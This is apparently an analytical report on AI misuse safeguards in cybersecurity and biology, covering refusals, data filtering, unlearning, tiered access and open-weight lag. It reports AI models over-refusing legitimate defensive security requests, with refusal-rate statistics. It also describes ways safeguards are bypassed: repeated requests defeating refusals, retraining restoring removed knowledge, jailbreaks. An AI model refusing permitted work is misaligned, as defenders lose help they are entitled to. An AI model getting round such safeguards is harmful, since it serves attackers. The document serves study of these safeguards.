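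| Hardened targets | Lowers t | Attackers already have a capable and willing model | Owners who don't install the protections |

### Where refusals make a difference

An attacker who is refused can turn to another model, so refusals deny the attacker only the refusing model's advantage over the next best option. In the earlier example of the deceptive email, refusals lower the success rate by 81 percentage points if the attacker has no other way to write it, but by only 9 if an unrestricted model could write it 80 per cent of the time.

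Filters on a capable closed model can prevent a lot of misuse. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters cut GPT-5.5's exploits from 120 to none, although the researchers did not try to get past them. Refusals in open-weight models offer much less protection. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. Developers also can't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable, because newer models lose less capability when jailbroken.

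Defenders can harden a target without any action by the model's developer. In ExploitGym, standard defenses reduced t to about 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.29 for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Developers can try to lower c by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns it.

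O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8 per cent of those in the main training phase. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents flagged by the list. The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

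The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after the initial training. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues also think the data may be the real obstacle. Their retraining text came from a research collection that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard the missing material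 is to find.

For some models, the data removed from training is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some models and compared these with unfiltered models, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the unfiltered models grew, their predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. For other proteins, both sets of models improved almost equally. But retraining the filtered models on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

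Filtering training data more precisely can have a stronger effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. The model trained without the individual words and phrases scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects.

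After both models received the same training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one. A developer may therefore be able to lower both capability (c) and willingness (w) in the same subject.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They removed medical documents from the training data and then, at regular intervals during training, made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The results below are for models with about 1 billion parameters. They show the increase in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers, over a model trained on unfiltered data.

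| Method | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | Retraining to recover (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Removing words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents and training against medicine | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Testers who measured only the finished model would have ranked unlearning first, because it made the model look the most ignorant of medicine. But retraining undid it almost as quickly as it undid document removal alone. Training against medicine took 20 times as much retraining to undo as document removal, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01 per cent of the text in the original training. Recovery here means predicting medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does. On medical questions, training against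 medicine no longer had an advantage over removing words and phrases by the end of a longer retraining run.

Filtering also fails when the attacker can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. The result matters less if the attacker could have read the same passage without a model.

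There is little evidence on whether filtering could stop a model from writing exploits. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. Exploit writing depends on specialised facts but also on ordinary programming skill and persistence, which developers want to keep. Tse and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which capabilities. Even in biology, the benefit is uncertain at larger scale, since OpenAI's filtering had little apparent effect on gpt-oss-120b's scores once its refusals were removed.

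### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approved-access programmes loosen the filters for vetted security workers, so a developer can allow a task for some users and block it for others. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and computer security. In Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted.

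Vetting leaves out many legitimate users, at least at first. The technology site tbreak reported that Anthropic had initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. However, all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5.1 scans code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. This lets them use the model's skill for that task without direct access to the model.

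Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, so giving both the same tasks would show how much Fable 5.1's extra safeguards prevent. ExploitGym makes this kind of comparison by testing GPT-5.5 with and without its filters. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in some tests to measure underlying capability and Fable 5.1 in others to measure what ordinary users get, and labels each result. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so a helpful-only version gives a better estimate of c on openly harmful tasks.

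The system also has a weakness, because anyone who gets past Fable 5.1's extra safeguards can use the same model as vetted users. Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 by the time of release, but someone could still find one.

An earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared the same weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed some risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the formula, this lowers c rather than w for those requests. Legitimate users still get an answer, but attackers get less skilled help. This safeguard prevents misuse only as long as the weaker model can't do the task.

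A developer could also remove the skill itself from the public version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and trained it mainly on that subject. Removing a module before deployment removes much of what the model learned about its subject. They tested this with virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in models with 800 million parameters. The results were close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, and producing five versions this way took about a fifth as much training compute.

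The missing knowledge was also harder to restore than knowledge removed by unlearning, although Roland and colleagues tested this with only about 500,000 tokens of retraining. They measured how well the models predicted text, and their security material was research papers. A model that predicts such papers badly might still be able to write attack code, so the method needs testing on practical tasks.

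### The cost to defenders

A refusal also withholds c from people with a good reason to ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examines a student competition in which models refused 291 of 2,390 legitimate requests, or 12.2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most useful work, at 43.8 per cent for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3 per cent for those about analysing malware. Models refused no requests about reading logs.

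The models refused 21.8 per cent of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. The requests that mentioned it could have been riskier, so the researchers reworded them to remove the mention, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have treated claims of permission as jailbreak attempts, which often include them.

These models date from 2024, and the refusal counts include vague answers as well as outright refusals, so the figures don't show how often current models refuse defenders' requests. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless work. They make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but are more likely to block a request than Claude Opus 5's. How much a mistake matters also depends on the user, since a student can reword a question but an automated defensive agent may stop in the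 middle of an incident.

### Judging a request by its content

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, by researchers at the security-evaluation company Irregular, advises developers to reduce such mistakes by judging what a request would accomplish and largely ignoring the user's stated purpose, which anyone can invent. Three leading models refused one request but accepted another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction.

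The framework rates each request on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would provide
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A model contributes little to an attack when it checks private code for common flaws. It contributes more when it writes exploits for those flaws, and it carries out nearly the whole operation when it finds targets and attacks them.

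Developers can then set their own rules. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes a strict policy that allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular warns that it would block much legitimate work. The ratings also rely on experts' judgement, so a developer would need to train software to rate requests at scale. An attacker can still split an operation into small requests that each look acceptable.

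The ratings assume that the model would carry out the request fully and correctly. They leave out c, so a request for an advanced exploit would get the same score for a weak model as for a strong one. A developer could correct this by multiplying both the offensive contribution and the defensive benefit by the model's measured success rate. Ignoring stated intent completely also seems too strict, since refusing someone who openly announces an attack would barely affect legitimate users.

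### Broad or narrow refusals

The case for broad refusals is that a single missed request could do more harm than thousands of mistaken refusals. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* points out that a small share of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Broad rules also leave a margin for error when testers have underestimated c or filters are easy to fool. Anthropic gives this kind of reason for Fable 5.1's wide margin, citing the model's improved cyber skills.

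Against this, broad refusals burden defenders who have to follow their employer's rules, while attackers can choose a model that refuses less. They can also block easy defensive work in order to prevent attacks that the model couldn't carry out. A rough calculation shows when these objections matter. Let m be the share of requests that come from attackers, b their success rate with the next best tool, and g the model's success rate on legitimate requests. Refusing all the requests is worthwhile if

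m × (c − b) × harm per attack > (1 − m) × g × value per legitimate answer

Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker and that a useful answer saves a legitimate user $5.

| Situation | c | b | g | Harm per attack needed to justify refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, no alternative | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | about $5,000 |
| Capable model, good alternative | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | about $45,000 |
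| Attack mostly beyond the model | 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 | about $225,000 |

These invented figures assume that refusals stop every attacker who relies on the model and that legitimate users have no alternative. If defenders can switch models too, refusals hinder them less. Even the last threshold is low compared with the damage from a severe attack, so broad refusals could still be justified for weak models under this calculation, but they need a much stronger justification when the model adds little to what an attacker can already do.

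Developers can also set different limits for different tasks. Anthropic lets every user look for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1, even though the model has stronger cyber skills than its predecessors. Finding flaws helps anyone who wants to fix them, and an attacker would still need a working exploit.

### Why a claim of inability expires

A developer may decide that a task needs no safeguards because the model can't do it. That conclusion goes out of date with the next model, and it doesn't show how soon the public will have an unrestricted model that can do the task.

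For computer security, AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 5 months before it.

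The lag was longer in a simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the estimate does not show how quickly open-weight models will match the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi K3 later outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

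If the 4-to-7-month lag held, a skill that first appeared in a closed model in January would be available in an open-weight model between May and August. Refusals and access controls on the closed model would then protect much less, because attackers could use the open-weight model instead. Defenders can use the closed model during the delay to find and fix flaws. Money may not be much of an obstacle for attackers. AISI estimates that a long run of the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

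An open-weight release needs a stronger claim that the model is unable to help an attacker, because the developer can't withdraw the model or add safeguards to existing copies. Testers have to consider what others could achieve by retraining it or giving it better tools, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. O'Brien and colleagues cite arguments that resistance to many kinds of retraining is good evidence that a model lacks an ability. However, failed attempts to restore the ability show only that those attempts weren't enough.

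Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly for catastrophic risks and publishing the findings. Its outside evaluators may test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Fable 5.1 has safeguards against this use. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Because this second conclusion is about what the model cannot do, Anthropic will have to test it again as its models improve.

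A test of a model without its safeguards can still be inconclusive. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk from harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. A developer in that position has to choose safeguards on the assumption that the model may be able to do the harm.
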